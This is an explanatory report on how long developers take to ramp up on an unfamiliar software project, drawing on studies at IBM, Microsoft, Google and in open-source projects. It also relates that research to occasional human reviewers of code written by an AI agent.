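# Ramp-up time for developers joining an unfamiliar software project

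## What does a developer have to learn when joining a project?

Ramp-up is the time a developer new to a software project takes to start working as well as its established members. Experienced developers go through it too. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* that developers frequently move into new teams, and even a very experienced engineer arrives at a new project without knowing where anything is or why it looks the way it does. New hires often need several weeks to catch up with their colleagues, according to *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017). People who only occasionally check on a project where an AI system writes the code face a related problem, because they have to judge work on something they do not fully know.

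### Basic terms

A codebase is the source code that a team maintains as one unit. A check-in, or commit, is a change recorded in the project's shared code. According to GitHub, a website where teams store and discuss code, a commit changes one or more files and records who made the change and when, usually with a short message explaining it.

Many projects do not let developers change the main version of the code directly. A developer makes the change on a branch, which is a parallel copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues then comment on the change line by line, automated tests run against it, the author revises it, and finally someone merges it into the main version.

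In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change. At Google, essentially every change is reviewed before it enters the codebase. A maintainer, an established member who knows the project, often decides whether to accept a change. Open Source Guides' *What does it mean to be a maintainer?* advises maintainers to write down the project's goals and turn away contributions that do not fit them, so they may reject code even if it is well written and has no errors.

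Ramp-up is what a newcomer goes through when joining a project, with or without the organisation's help, so it differs from onboarding. *Onboarding Software Developers and Teams in Three Globally Distributed Legacy Projects*, by Britto, Cruzes and colleagues, defines onboarding as supporting new employees in their social and performance adjustment to the job. A company could run a two-week onboarding programme and still have newcomers who take six months to ramp up.

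Developers keep their general programming skill when they change projects, but they have to rebuild most of their project knowledge, meaning knowledge specific to one project. "Newcomer" here therefore means anyone new to the project, whatever their general experience.

### The "ramp-up problem"

Sim and Holt (1998) named the difficulty in *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*. They compared joining a development team to moving to a new country for work, where the immigrant has to learn the job, the local customs and sometimes a new language. They interviewed four "software immigrants", all recent hires at one large company, and found seven patterns in their experience, which they grouped into four categories. Mehrotra and Berry, in *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, single out three of the findings: mentoring worked but took a lot of the mentor's time, administrative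 and environmental troubles were a major frustration, and the first tasks were often open-ended problems.

Four people at one company are too few to support much of a general claim. All four were also new to the employer as well as to the project, so if one of them struggled with a form or a password, it would be hard to tell whether the project or the company was at fault. The name still caught on, and by 2001 it had appeared in research on volunteer projects, in *The ramp-up challenge in open-source software projects* (Cubranic, 2001).

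### Eighteen newcomers at IBM

In *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (2010), Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues tried to separate learning about a project from learning about the employer. In their first four interviews, they found that developers new to IBM talked mainly about finding their way around the company, and that very young projects were not yet settled enough for anyone to learn. So they then looked for experienced developers who had recently joined a project at least six months old.

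The sample was 18 newcomers on 18 projects, in eight countries and in teams of 4 to 80 developers. Four had only just joined IBM, and another four had been there for more than ten years. All but one had joined their project within the previous year, so the experience was still fresh.

Each participant filled in a short questionnaire, then sketched the project as they might to introduce it to another developer with similar skills. An hour-long telephone interview followed, ending with the participant explaining the drawing. The researchers labelled passages in each transcript, compared the labels across people and built their theory from the resulting groups. This method, called grounded theory, is useful for finding out what kinds of things matter to people, but it is a poor way to measure how much each one matters. The questions changed during the study, and Dagenais and colleagues warn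 against reading their counts as frequencies.

The theory holds that three factors largely decide how well a newcomer settles in.

Developers start with a phase of early experimentation, which rarely lasted more than two weeks. When the researchers asked what had been most valuable in getting up to speed, half of the participants said it was being able to compile the code and run the product, because they could then change things and see what happened. One participant committed a bug fix at the end of his first day. Another submitted one in his first week, although he knew neither the programming language nor the development environment. Trying things usually worked better than studying, but there were exceptions. One newcomer who knew nothing of the subject or the style of programming needed a course before he could try anything.

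Dagenais and colleagues call the slower work internalizing structures and cultures. A newcomer gradually learns how the parts of the product fit together and how the team works, much of which nobody has written down. One participant who had succeeded at this guessed that he knew "maybe five percent of the product", but he knew where to look when a bug came in and where a new feature should go. An explanation can also come too early. Another participant thought a colleague might well have explained the architecture to him properly on his first day, but he had seen too little of the code to retain the explanation and would have got more from it a week or two later.

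Progress validation means checking frequently that the newcomer is heading in the right direction. Some teams did this in short daily meetings, where newcomers had to say what they were working on and colleagues could offer pointers. In teams that checked less often, newcomers tended to stay stuck on a problem for a few hours to a few days, partly because they felt they should solve it alone.

Sim and Holt had seen hints of the same thing. Of the four newcomers they studied, the three who began with low-level details did better than the one who tried to understand the architecture first. The IBM interviews suggest combining the two approaches, since the newcomers who started well got a brief overview of the whole and then small, concrete tasks such as fixing simple bugs.

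Dagenais and colleagues went back to seven participants with a two-page summary, and all seven said that it matched their experience. This is some support for the three factors, but it is weak, since people recognise themselves fairly easily in any sensible description. Mehrotra and Berry later obtained 14 of the transcripts to study whether newcomers do better with tasks where ignorance of the subject is an advantage (they found "very marginal support"). In their tally, four newcomers said that reading product documentation had helped them, two said the same of compiling the code, and one of fixing bugs. This does not contradict the case for early experimentation, because reading can help and still be slower than trying, but any ranking of the two rests on reports from only a few people.

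### The part that newcomers needed most

Dagenais and colleagues found that, of the things newcomers had to learn about the product itself, only low-level design and runtime behaviour generally played a crucial role. Low-level design is how the parts of a single component fit together, such as which function calls which and what data each one keeps. Runtime behaviour is what that code does when the program runs, in what order and with what effects elsewhere.

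Most of the tasks newcomers received dealt with the details of particular components, so they had to understand how a component worked internally to know whether a change was correct and what else it would affect. They wanted to know the architecture mostly for orientation, and they could usually finish a task without fully understanding the product's subject matter.

Yet teams had often documented this knowledge least. In many cases there was not even a simple overview, so newcomers asked colleagues, looked for similar code to copy, or changed something and watched what broke. Tools were of limited help, even with questions like "When is this method called?", because the newcomers did not know which components outside their own depended on their work, so they had to ask a person.

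The sketches may partly explain this. Eleven participants drew the architecture and only two drew anything about low-level design, although 14 described it as important in their interviews. Developers seem to focus on architecture when they introduce a project to someone else. If they write documentation the same way, it will lack the details a newcomer needs for the first bug fix. Dagenais and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and 18 sketches are not enough to prove it.

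### Eight parts of project knowledge

The IBM study lists nineteen features that newcomers had to get to know, from software architecture to the layout of the office. Some, such as documentation and mentoring, are ways of learning about a project rather than things to know about it. This report leaves those out and merges the rest into eight parts of project knowledge. The list uses one invented example throughout, a payroll system that pays the 6,000 staff of a hospital group every month.

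1. Access and working environment: the accounts, permissions and installed software without which nobody can run the program. A payroll newcomer needs a login for the code server, a test database full of made-up employees, and a laptop that can build and start the system. At IBM, getting a fully working environment took between one week and two months.
2. Tools and technologies: the programming language, libraries and tools in use. The payroll system uses a common language and an ordinary database, plus a report generator that a former colleague wrote and nobody outside the hospitals has ever seen. The IBM newcomers had little trouble with technologies in general, but tools unique to one team often left them to trial and error.
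3. Architecture: the main components and how they connect. One payroll component collects hours from the time clocks on the wards, another calculates pay, and a third sends the payment file to the bank.
4. Low-level design and runtime behaviour: what happens inside those components. The pay calculator rounds overtime to the quarter-hour before it applies the night rate, and a job that runs every night recalculates the last three months for anyone whose hours have changed. A newcomer who swaps the rounding and the night rate also alters back pay for months that everyone thought were closed.
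5. Design rationale and history: the reasons why the code is as it is, including the alternatives that the team rejected. The payroll tax function rounds down where everything else rounds to the nearest cent, which looks like a mistake. An old entry in the issue tracker, the project's list of bugs and requests, explains that the tax office demands it. One IBM newcomer met a real case of this kind, when a colleague told him that the "bug" in front of him was intentional and was there to comply with a standard.
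6. Product domain: the subject that the software deals with. For payroll this includes pension contributions, parental leave and the union agreement on night shifts.
7. Process and conventions: how the team plans, tests and accepts work. Nobody on the payroll project merges a change in the three days before payday, and any change to the tax code must first reproduce last year's payslips correctly.
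8. People and who knows what: whom to ask, whom to trust and who owns which piece. Ana wrote the tax code, Tom in the finance department can interpret the union agreement, and a separate team has to approve any change to the bank file. One of the IBM participants reckoned that taking an architecture question to a colleague whose strength was Java would cost an hour.

These kinds of knowledge overlap. For example, odd rounding in a tax function is part of the low-level design, the reason for it is part of the project's history, and the rule behind it comes from the domain. A newcomer can know one of these without the others, which leads to mistakes.

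In *Characterizing the transfer of program comprehension in onboarding*, Yates, Power and Buckley (2021) describe twelve sessions they recorded at eight organisations, in which an expert explained code to a newcomer. One newcomer could read the code but did not know why part of it had been written that way. He later noticed that the expert had written by hand a function that a standard library already offered. He took this for an oversight, used the library's version and ran into errors he could not explain. The expert had met the same errors earlier and had written his own function because the library's did not work with that particular database.

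The same recordings provide a partial check on the list of eight. Yates and colleagues found that the experts' explanations covered the code's structure, how it works, why it is there, and what has changed or is about to change. The first three closely match architecture, low-level design and design rationale. The fourth is a useful correction to any fixed list, because a codebase under active development contains temporary fixes, dead code and conventions the team has since abandoned. Newcomers have to learn which parts of what they see are still valid.

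### The occasional reviewer

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work, such as writing and testing code, with little human direction. If an agent works on the payroll system, someone still has to decide whether to accept its changes. That person may be a maintainer who works on the project every day, or an occasional reviewer, who judges an AI agent's work on a project at intervals and does not work on the project in between. For example, an engineer might open the payroll project every second month and find thirty pull requests waiting.

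Google's rules for ordinary code review illustrate what this engineer has to decide. A change needs three approvals, though one person may give all three. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, and asks whether it will be easy to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Someone with a qualification in the programming language checks style and good practice. Knowing the language helps a lot with the style check, but the owner's questions are hard to answer without knowing the project.

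The comparison between an occasional reviewer and a newcomer is an inference, because Sim and Holt, and Dagenais and colleagues, interviewed only people who had joined a team to work in it. But both reviewers and newcomers face code they did not write, and both have to work out whether a change is correct and what else it affects. Low-level design was so important to the newcomers at IBM for this reason. Both can also mistake a deliberate oddity for an error, or fail to notice when someone has "corrected" one.

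Unlike a newcomer, an occasional reviewer may once have known the project well and does not have to write the change. But a newcomer works on the project every day, tries things out, and hears from colleagues when something is wrong, and so knows more each week. The occasional reviewer is away between reviews, while the agent keeps changing the code.

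## How long does it take to reach full productivity?

Estimates run from a few weeks to more than three years, largely because people mean different things by "productive". For example, a developer who joins a hospital payroll project in January might correct a misspelt word on the payslip in her second week. By June she might close as many tasks a month as her colleagues but not yet be allowed to work on the pension rules. She might change how the system calculates back pay in her second winter, and decide whether to replace the component that sends money to the bank in her fourth year. Researchers have measured rough equivalents of several of these milestones, which can be years apart.

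### Counting tasks and weighing them

In *Developer fluency*, Zhou and Mockus (2010) studied this question because outsourcing was bringing many new developers into existing projects at once, which lowered productivity and delayed the work. Their study covered three small and medium-sized projects and one large one.

Developers finished more tasks per month the longer they had been on a project, until their output levelled off. This happened within a few months in the three smaller projects and after up to twelve months in the large one. A manager who counts closed tasks would see newcomers catch up at about this point.

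But the tasks kept getting harder after that. When Zhou and Mockus counted a hard task as more output than an easy one, the plateau disappeared and output rose for the whole three years they measured. For example, suppose the payroll developer closes ten tasks in June and ten in June two years later. An experienced colleague would need half a day for each of the first ten and two days for each of the second ten. Her monthly count is the same, but she is doing four times as much work.

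They also looked at task centrality, which is how important a task is to the project. It covers the task's impact on customers, the whole system, the team and the project's future. In the payroll system, work on the bank file matters to the customer because a mistake would leave 6,000 people unpaid. A change to the way the pay calculator stores hours could affect every other component. All the developers depend on the shared test setup, so changes to it affect the whole team. The format chosen for pay records matters to the project's future because the hospitals will use it for decades.

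Central tasks are not always difficult. The change to the bank file might be a single line, while a bug in a report that only one person reads could take a week to fix. In the four projects, the centrality of developers' tasks rose at a roughly steady rate over the three years on all four dimensions.

Zhou and Mockus (2014), in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, later wrote that developers on a large project needed three years to handle its central tasks fluently. Task centrality was still rising when the measurements ended, so fluency in that kind of work could take longer.

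The time it takes just to learn the project could also be shorter. Developers become better programmers in general over three years, and the adjusted output would include that improvement. Centrality also depends on trust, because somebody has to assign the important work. A manager might wait two years before letting a developer change the bank file, even if the developer could have done so safely after one.

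The 2014 paper also gives reasons to be careful with such numbers. Some developers commit a change only after testing it completely and others commit as they go, so two people with the same number of commits may have done very different amounts of work. Zhou and Mockus, whose own result comes from four projects, add that relationships found in one project often change in another, and they expected many published results in software engineering to weaken as researchers collected more data.

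*The Onion Patch* (Jergensen, Sarma and Wagstrom, 2011), however, found that the longer developers had been with a project, the less central their contributions were. It studied six projects from GNOME, an open-source desktop environment for Linux. New developers and those who had been active for two to five releases made about equally central contributions, while very experienced developers tended to move away from writing code.

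The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Jergensen and colleagues measured how close a contribution came to the core of the source code, while Zhou and Mockus included effects on customers and on the team. A veteran who spends most of the week planning releases and answering questions could score low on the first measure and high on the second.

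An occasional reviewer who has to approve a change to the bank file is judging work central to the project, so the early plateau in task counts is probably the wrong measure of how much that person needs to know. This is an inference, because the developers in these studies were writing changes rather than judging an AI agent's.

### Check-ins, lines and files at Microsoft

Rastogi and colleagues defined the end of ramp-up more explicitly in a 2015 study of eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure, with several thousand developers in total. For each group, the researchers calculated the median number of check-ins that existing employees made in a given period, and the median number of lines and files they changed. They considered a new hire ramped up on a measure once the new hire reached the group's median for it.

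The researchers kept the number of months this took confidential. They reported each time as a percentage of the longest one, so the three measures can still be compared. Newcomers caught up first on check-ins, then on lines changed, and last on files changed.

| Measure | Median ramp-up time in the eight groups, as a share of the longest | Extra time for mid-level hires, compared with entry level | Extra time for senior hires, compared with entry level |
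|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ins | 32–45% | about 5% | about 5% |
| Lines changed | 45–81% | about 13% | about 6% |
| Files changed | 68–100% | about 22% | about 22% |

Rastogi and colleagues treat frequent check-ins as a sign that someone knows the process, and lines changed as a rough sign of effort. Changing many files requires a developer to understand how those files relate to each other, so it makes sense that newcomers caught up on this measure last. This also fits the IBM interviews, in which newcomers struggled to find out which other components depended on their work. Catching up on files took roughly twice as long as catching up on check-ins, so a company that counted only check-ins would consider its newcomers ready about halfway through their ramp-up.

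The difference between product groups also depends on the measure. All the groups took a fairly similar time to reach full productivity when measured by check-ins, but the slowest took nearly twice as long as the fastest when measured by lines changed.

Experienced hires took longer than entry-level hires to get started. In the study, mid-level hires had one to three years of experience or a higher qualification such as a doctorate, and senior hires had more than three years. The median first check-in for both groups came about 20% later than for entry-level hires, and both were slower on the other measures in the table too. Perhaps Microsoft gave them harder first tasks, or more planning and design work that does not appear in the check-in records. The figures are not adjusted for task difficulty, so it is unclear whether this explains the delay. Senior hires' first check-ins clustered around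 the median, while those of mid-level hires varied widely.

Most newcomers made their first check-in early, with the median in each group only about 4 to 10% of the longest time on record. But the slowest quarter of new hires in one group took more than 43% of that longest time, compared with at least 14% in the quickest group.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether developers who make their first check-in quickly also complete the rest of their ramp-up quickly. They correlated the time to the first check-in with the time from there to full ramp-up. A correlation of +1 would mean that the slowest to start were always the slowest afterwards, 0 would mean no relation, and −1 would mean that the slowest to start were always the fastest afterwards.

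The text of the paper gives correlations from −0.39 to +0.10, but its table lists values from −0.52 to +0.13. The range in the text matches the table's row for lines changed, so it probably omits the other two rows by mistake. The conclusion that an early first check-in did not predict an early finish still holds, since 21 of the 24 correlations are zero or negative. In the group with the value of −0.52, newcomers who checked in early tended to need longer afterwards to catch up on files. One possible reason is that those who checked in late had already spent time learning, and the time to catch up is counted only from the first check-in.

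The finish line itself is fairly lenient. About half of all existing employees are below their own median, by definition. The study also counted people who had transferred from elsewhere in Microsoft as existing employees, even if they were new to the product. Some of the "established" developers were therefore probably still ramping up, which would lower the standard that new hires had to meet. (Someone who returned after at least a year away, on the other hand, counted as a new hire, because the company's technology and practices change so fast.)

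Check-ins also miss much of what developers do. In the survey that accompanied the measurements, new hires mentioned activities including testing, debugging and planning. A newcomer who spends two weeks finding out why a colleague's code fails has learned a lot about the project but may have nothing to check in.

In a 2017 study, Rastogi and colleagues found that former interns, and new hires who worked close to the core development team, did better than others at first. Their lead later shrank but did not disappear.

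### Google's ramp-up metrics

Google wanted to know whether changes to its training made new engineers ramp up faster, so it needed a measure it could apply to large groups. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023), part of a column series by Collin Green, Ciera Jaspan and their colleagues, describes research on this. *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, explains how Google's measure was developed.

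The researchers started with logs from Google's development tools and narrowed a set of candidate metrics to three. They then surveyed new engineers, with a final sample of more than 3,000. The engineers rated how far they had ramped up on 17 key tasks, and the researchers compared these ratings with the metrics.

Two of the three measures, normalised active coding time per line of code and normalised number of lines submitted, were reasonable stand-ins for ramp-up. As engineers spent longer at Google, they coded faster, submitted more lines and felt more ramped up.

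This is useful support, but the large sample makes it look stronger than it is. Any two measures that both rise during someone's first months will correlate to some extent, whatever they track. The engineers' own ratings could also reflect growing confidence as much as growing ability.

The Google researchers warn that the metrics are "highly erratic and noisy on an individual level" and say that nobody should use them to evaluate a single person. For example, if a payroll developer spends three weeks on a fault in the night-shift calculation and fixes it by deleting forty lines, the metrics will make her look very unproductive that month. Such months matter much less in an average over hundreds of new engineers.

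To test the metrics on a real change, the researchers studied Google's move to remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic. New engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up. The pandemic also changed much else in people's lives, so remote onboarding may not explain the whole delay. DX reports only the increase, without the usual ramp-up time. Six extra weeks would be a much bigger setback if engineers normally needed three months than if they needed two years.

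### What practitioners and vendors estimate

Teams without such measurements can still ask people. Buchan, MacDonell and Yang (2019), in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development*, interviewed eight developers and three testers from eight organisations in Auckland. All worked in small teams that developed software in short cycles and were new to the subject their product dealt with. The last interview question was how long it had taken them to feel like a productive part of the team.

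The answers ranged from two to six months. Buchan and colleagues suggest that an organisation should expect to support a new team member for around three months.

One experienced developer felt confident after the first month and in full control after the second. A newcomer to the technology spent three weeks learning it, and after roughly another month and a half could finish regular tasks with some help. A graduate four months in could work alone but still got confused by the team's process and did not feel part of the team. Whether the graduate had finished ramping up depends on whether the test is working alone, understanding the process or feeling part of the team. Most of the interviewees judged ramp-up by whether they could do the tasks.

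Experienced hires at Microsoft were slower on every measure, while here they reported being quicker. The two groups may have done different kinds of work, or experienced developers may feel confident sooner, regardless of what their check-ins would show.

The researchers recruited these eleven people through their own networks and relied on their memories, so the answers cannot settle how long ramp-up takes. Still, their range broadly matches the smaller projects that Zhou and Mockus studied, where task counts levelled off after a few months. A newcomer to a modest project can probably do ordinary tasks without much help after a few months. None of these estimates provides much evidence about the tasks that come later.

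Companies that sell software for managing developers often quote a ramp-up of three to six months. This matches what practitioners say but adds little evidence, because such figures often come without a sample, a measure or a clear definition of full productivity. The companies also benefit when ramp-up looks slow and expensive.

*Engineering Investment and Business Alignment*, from the vendor Jellyfish, clearly distinguishes onboarding time, which ends when an engineer begins to deliver any value, from ramp time, which ends when the engineer consistently delivers what the position calls for. But managers decide what a position calls for, so two companies could apply this definition to the same developer and get ramp times several months apart.

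The vendor BlueOptima's *optimising a developers onboarding for future success* reports that developers who joined in January were at least 14% more productive in their first six months than those who joined in April, July or October, and recommends hiring early in the year. It measures productivity as total "coding effort", the company's own metric, divided by the number of developers.

Holidays, rather than better onboarding, could explain this result. In much of the world, the six months from January to June include neither the main summer holidays nor Christmas, while each of the other three periods includes at least one of them. If holidays are the cause, a company that moved its hiring to January might only postpone its developers' time off until after those six months.

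The range of three to six months also fits several definitions of full productivity. It could describe how long developers take to feel confident, or how long their task count takes to level off in a small project. It is too short for the large project, where task counts took twelve months to level off, and for the centrality of developers' work, which was still increasing after three years.

### Open source: most newcomers leave first

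Volunteers, unlike a company's new hires, have no official first day from which to measure ramp-up time. A volunteer may use a program for years, read its code for a month and then send in a fix, so the measured time to a first accepted change depends heavily on the chosen starting point.

Even a developer's first recorded change can be misleading. *Newcomer OSS-Candidates* (2021), a study of novice developers on GitHub, found that a person's first commit might be only a test, and the researchers had to filter out such cases by hand. The novices were also at very different stages when they were studied. It can take a long time to find out whether someone will join a project at all.

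Two recent studies instead timed a later milestone, becoming a core contributor. *Do Good, Stay Longer* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) traced 92,721 contributors to 375 GitHub projects, with data up to August 2025. It defined the core as the smallest group of contributors who together made 80% of a project's commits. If a project has 1,000 commits and its three busiest contributors made 500, 200 and 100, those three are the core.

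The researchers recalculated this group every week and noted when each newcomer first entered it. They left out anyone who joined it during a project's first twelve weeks, since founders usually dominate that period.

Only 9.5% of contributors ever reached core status. Within a year of their first commit, 5.0% had reached it in conventional projects, and 7.3% in projects with a social purpose, such as software that helps health workers track outbreaks. Those who reached it took a median of 28 weeks, with times ranging from 12 weeks to 312 weeks (six years). This median excludes the nine in ten contributors who never became core, so it does not mean that a typical newcomer will reach core status after 28 weeks.

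Many contributors barely start ramping up. In the median conventional project, 57% made only one contribution, compared with 25% in the median project with a social purpose.

*Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) left out people who had made fewer than three commits. It matched each of 2,001 newcomers who had joined through organised events, such as Google Summer of Code, with someone who had joined the same project independently and made a similar number of commits. Of the event participants, 12.1% became core contributors, after a median of 7.5 months, compared with 9.6% of the independent newcomers, after a median of 9.0 months. Because core status depends on commits, matching people by commits may have understated the difference between the two groups.

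Ouf and Guizani also measured how long people stayed, counting anyone inactive for more than five months as having left. Half of the independent newcomers had left after 4.8 months, well before the successful ones typically reached the core.

These shares are not failure rates, because many people fix the one bug that annoys them and never meant to return. Companies select their newcomers and pay them to stay, so far fewer drop out. *Assessing New Hires' Programming Productivity Through UMETRIX* (2023) followed 101 new hires at several companies. Five lost their place in the training programme because of poor performance or lack of commitment, and another six could not deliver their work on time.

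Based on their data, Ouf and colleagues recommend getting to know a project before making major contributions, though this advice deserves some suspicion. Newcomers who began quietly and did more towards the end of the period took a median of 21 weeks to become core contributors. Those who were most active early on and then eased off took 51 weeks in projects with a social purpose and 60 in conventional ones.

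But "early" and "late" here refer to a share of each person's own journey, because the researchers scaled every journey to the same length. The slow group peaked about a fifth of the way through, or around week 10 to 12 of a journey lasting 51 to 60 weeks. The fast group sped up about three fifths of the way through its 21 weeks, or around week 13. Both groups therefore became busy about the same number of weeks after joining. The main difference is that the fast group kept going until it reached the core, while the slow group slowed down.

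This is a rough calculation from medians and typical curves, but the paper's other results support the same conclusion. The number of lines someone changed in their first 90 days was the best predictor of whether they would become a core developer, and a newcomer who held back would score lower on that measure. Reading the code first may still be a good idea, but these data give little reason to delay contributing.

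Core status also differs from full productivity in a company. At Microsoft, a new hire had to match the median existing employee to count as fully productive, while in the median conventional open-source project only 5.3% of contributors belonged to the core. A newcomer could work as well as most established members and never come close to joining the core. But in a project with very few active contributors, a few weeks of steady work might be enough to join it.

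Becoming a core contributor does not make someone a maintainer, because a person can write a large share of the code while others still decide what to accept. Of the contributors who became core, only 3.2% in conventional projects and 13.4% in those with a social purpose had already received the right to commit directly. Jergensen and colleagues point out that most projects give newcomers that right only after they have proved themselves to the active members. Becoming a maintainer therefore probably takes longer than becoming core, though neither of the 2026 studies measured how long it takes.

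## What do newcomers say holds them up?

Newcomers in companies often blame missing documentation, slow access to the systems they need, and old code whose authors have left. Volunteers in open source, where no manager hands out the work, complain most about not knowing where to start. In both settings, people also lose time because they can't find anyone to ask or are reluctant to ask. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which cover the problems people noticed but seldom how many hours they lost.

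### Documentation, access and other people's code

Besides counting check-ins, Rastogi and colleagues surveyed recent hires at Microsoft. They first interviewed four new hires for half an hour each and used the answers to list factors that might affect the time to a first check-in. They then sent the survey to 1,189 developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months, and 411 completed it. Developers in that range had been there long enough to meet the usual obstacles but not so long that they would have forgotten them.

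A lack of proper project documentation increased the time to first check-in according to 267 people and decreased it according to 75. Another 63 either saw no effect or did not know, which the researchers counted as a single answer.

Oddly, almost one in five respondents said that missing documentation had sped them up. A few may really have started coding sooner because they had nothing to read. But some probably misread the scale, since "decrease" is easy to choose for something that makes work harder. The answers about mentors are odd too, because in two product groups the most common one was that having a mentor strongly increased ramp-up time. If people did misread the scale, more than two thirds of respondents may have meant to blame missing documentation.

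The researchers also compared the most common answers in seven of the eight product groups (nobody from the eighth replied). Lack of documentation caused a strong delay in five groups and a moderate one in the other two. Getting access and permissions delayed newcomers in all seven, and so did working on code that depended on other people's work. Legacy code (old code that a team still relies on) delayed them in six.

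Other obstacles affected only some groups. In one group, joining shortly before a release strongly delayed the first check-in, but four other groups reported no effect. Perhaps the first group accepted few changes from anyone just before a release. Some new hires ramped up more slowly because they arrived just after a release, when there was little code to write. In most groups, neither finding someone to review the code nor a change of manager made a difference.

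New hires in all seven groups also said that preparatory work, such as reviewing colleagues' code, delayed their first check-in. This delay is not necessarily a problem, because a newcomer may learn more about the project from a week of reading other people's changes than from a week spent on a small fix.

When asked about other causes of delay, new hires most often mentioned needing a mentor or manager to talk to. They again brought up documentation, which they said was scattered over several places, in different formats, and partly out of date. They also mentioned the time it took to set up their computers, the size of the codebase and a lack of confidence to change anything.

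A new hire wrote on Microsoft's developer website that a week before starting, they had been producing about 2,000 lines of code a day. In their first week at Microsoft, they wrote about ten lines, which did not compile. Setting up the development environment alone took a couple of weeks, and much of what they needed to know about the code existed only in colleagues' heads.

### Being stuck and not asking

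Newcomers cannot report obstacles they have not noticed, so it helps to watch them at work. In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job* (2008), Begel and Simon observed eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours during their first six months. The graduates could program, write design specifications and persist with difficult problems. Begel and Simon sorted the ways they got stuck into communication, collaboration, technical matters, cognition (how they thought about a problem) and orientation (finding their way around).

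Third Bit's *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008) gives more detail, from a listener's notes on Begel's conference talk about the work. The graduates had trouble navigating large, old codebases when they did not use written documentation, reproducing bugs, and using new tools. They were also bad at knowing when they were stuck. According to the notes, Begel's main conclusion was that their problems came mostly from poor communication and much less from weak technical skills.

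Begel and Simon's chapter in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010) describes a new developer, Vadim, whose seemingly technical problem could be solved by asking the right person. He could not reproduce a bug, and a colleague who read the report with him saw that it was ambiguous. They wrote to the person who had filed it. The colleague then found out that this person worked in the same building and asked whether Vadim would like to go and see him.

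In *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*, Begel and Simon (2008) explain much of the behaviour of the graduates they observed as newcomer socialisation, the process of learning to be a member of an organisation. On this view, a graduate who spends a day stuck may be trying to look competent as well as fix the bug. Eight graduates at one company cannot show how common this is, and people may behave differently with a researcher beside them.

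More experienced developers also hesitate to ask questions. Ju and colleagues interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a new team, and some held back because they felt unsafe or did not want to bother anyone. One lost confidence when a co-worker joked about how slow she was, although she knew the co-worker did not mean it. Another was building a feature with other teams and could not get timely feedback because they would not review his pull requests.

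Ju and colleagues then surveyed 189 developers. Of these, 98% agreed that newcomers learn well in a supportive environment where they can ask questions freely, and 90% said the same of complete and up-to-date documentation. These percentages are weak evidence of which matters more, because hardly anyone would disagree with either statement.

It gets harder to ask when there is no neighbouring desk. Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Please Turn Your Cameras On*, invited 1,000 software engineers who had joined Microsoft between January and June 2020 to take a survey, and 267 replied. All were working from home because of the pandemic. An open question about their difficulties produced six themes:

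- communicating and collaborating with teammates
- asking for help
- building a connection with the team
- finding documentation
- technical problems, such as setting up the development environment
- getting hardware and permissions

One respondent asked for less help than usual because they no longer ran into people in the corridor and disliked sending half-formed questions in writing. Another had to redo some work because quick emails and chats had left misunderstandings about the task. A third needed close to two weeks to set up the development environment. Nobody had documented the common problems, so a team member usually had to help.

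Some newcomers complained that they had too little documentation, some that pages were outdated, and some that they had plenty but could not find what they needed. One respondent described "both an information glut and an indexing dearth".

About 62% of those who answered said their difficulties were definitely or probably specific to COVID-19. Yet new hires in offices had complained about documentation and permissions years before. Rodeghero and colleagues suggest that remote work makes gaps in documentation a bigger problem, which seems plausible, because a newcomer in an office can fill many of them by asking someone nearby. It would also fit the slower ramp-up at Google after onboarding went remote. But the researchers did not measure how important each difficulty was, and their respondents had been in the job for anywhere from a few days to half a year.

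### Old code and distant experts

Britto and colleagues studied projects where the distance was permanent. They chose three companies for convenience: a Polish IT services firm, a supplier of public transport systems with developers in Poland and product owners in Norway, and the telecommunications company Ericsson. In 2016 and early 2017 they interviewed just over thirty people, alone or in groups, including developers, managers and a software architect. At Ericsson they also held a workshop in which five developers from India separately wrote down what had made learning difficult and then discussed it.

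All three companies had large amounts of legacy code, and at two of them many of the developers who wrote it had left. Ericsson's product was almost twenty years old. Ten of its nineteen teams were in India, while the main experts were in Sweden. A newcomer in India who wanted to know why a component behaved strangely might therefore have to ask someone in another time zone about code whose author had left.

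All the companies had an intranet or wiki, but interviewees at two of them said parts of the documentation were outdated or not detailed enough. Newcomers had to keep talking to their mentors instead. One developer knew who could help him but found it hard to ask someone he had never really met. After he had visited the other site, he said, asking for help was almost like going to another room. An interviewee at a remote site had trouble finding out how the project was managed and which tests and forms it required. Some of this came up in meetings at the other site that he did not know about.

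Britto and colleagues did not compare ramp-up times between local and remote newcomers, but they cite a study by Smite and van Solingen, who followed work that a Dutch company outsourced to India. Developers who started in India took longer to learn than those who started in the Netherlands, mainly because they were far from the people who knew the requirements and the code, and had few experienced colleagues nearby. The developers in the Netherlands also received more attention and training, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

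### The catalogue of open-source barriers

Volunteers have no manager to give them a laptop, a mentor or a first task. Researchers had often mentioned the difficulties these newcomers face, but mostly in studies of other topics. In *Barriers Faced by Newcomers to Open Source Projects*, Steinmacher, Silva and Gerosa (2014) systematically searched the literature, found 21 studies with evidence of such difficulties, and sorted the results into 15 barriers in five groups.

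*Overcoming Social Barriers when Contributing to Open Source Software Projects*, by Steinmacher, Gerosa and colleagues, describes how the catalogue then grew as the researchers added practitioners' accounts. They collected feedback from nine students who had contributed to open-source projects and 24 answers to an open question sent to nine projects. They labelled the passages that described a difficulty, grouped the labels into a preliminary model, and used it to prepare interviews with 35 developers from 13 projects. The interviewees included established members, newcomers and people who had given up. Altogether the practitioners came from 19 projects, ranging from a small text editor with 42,000 lines of code to Firefox with 12 million.

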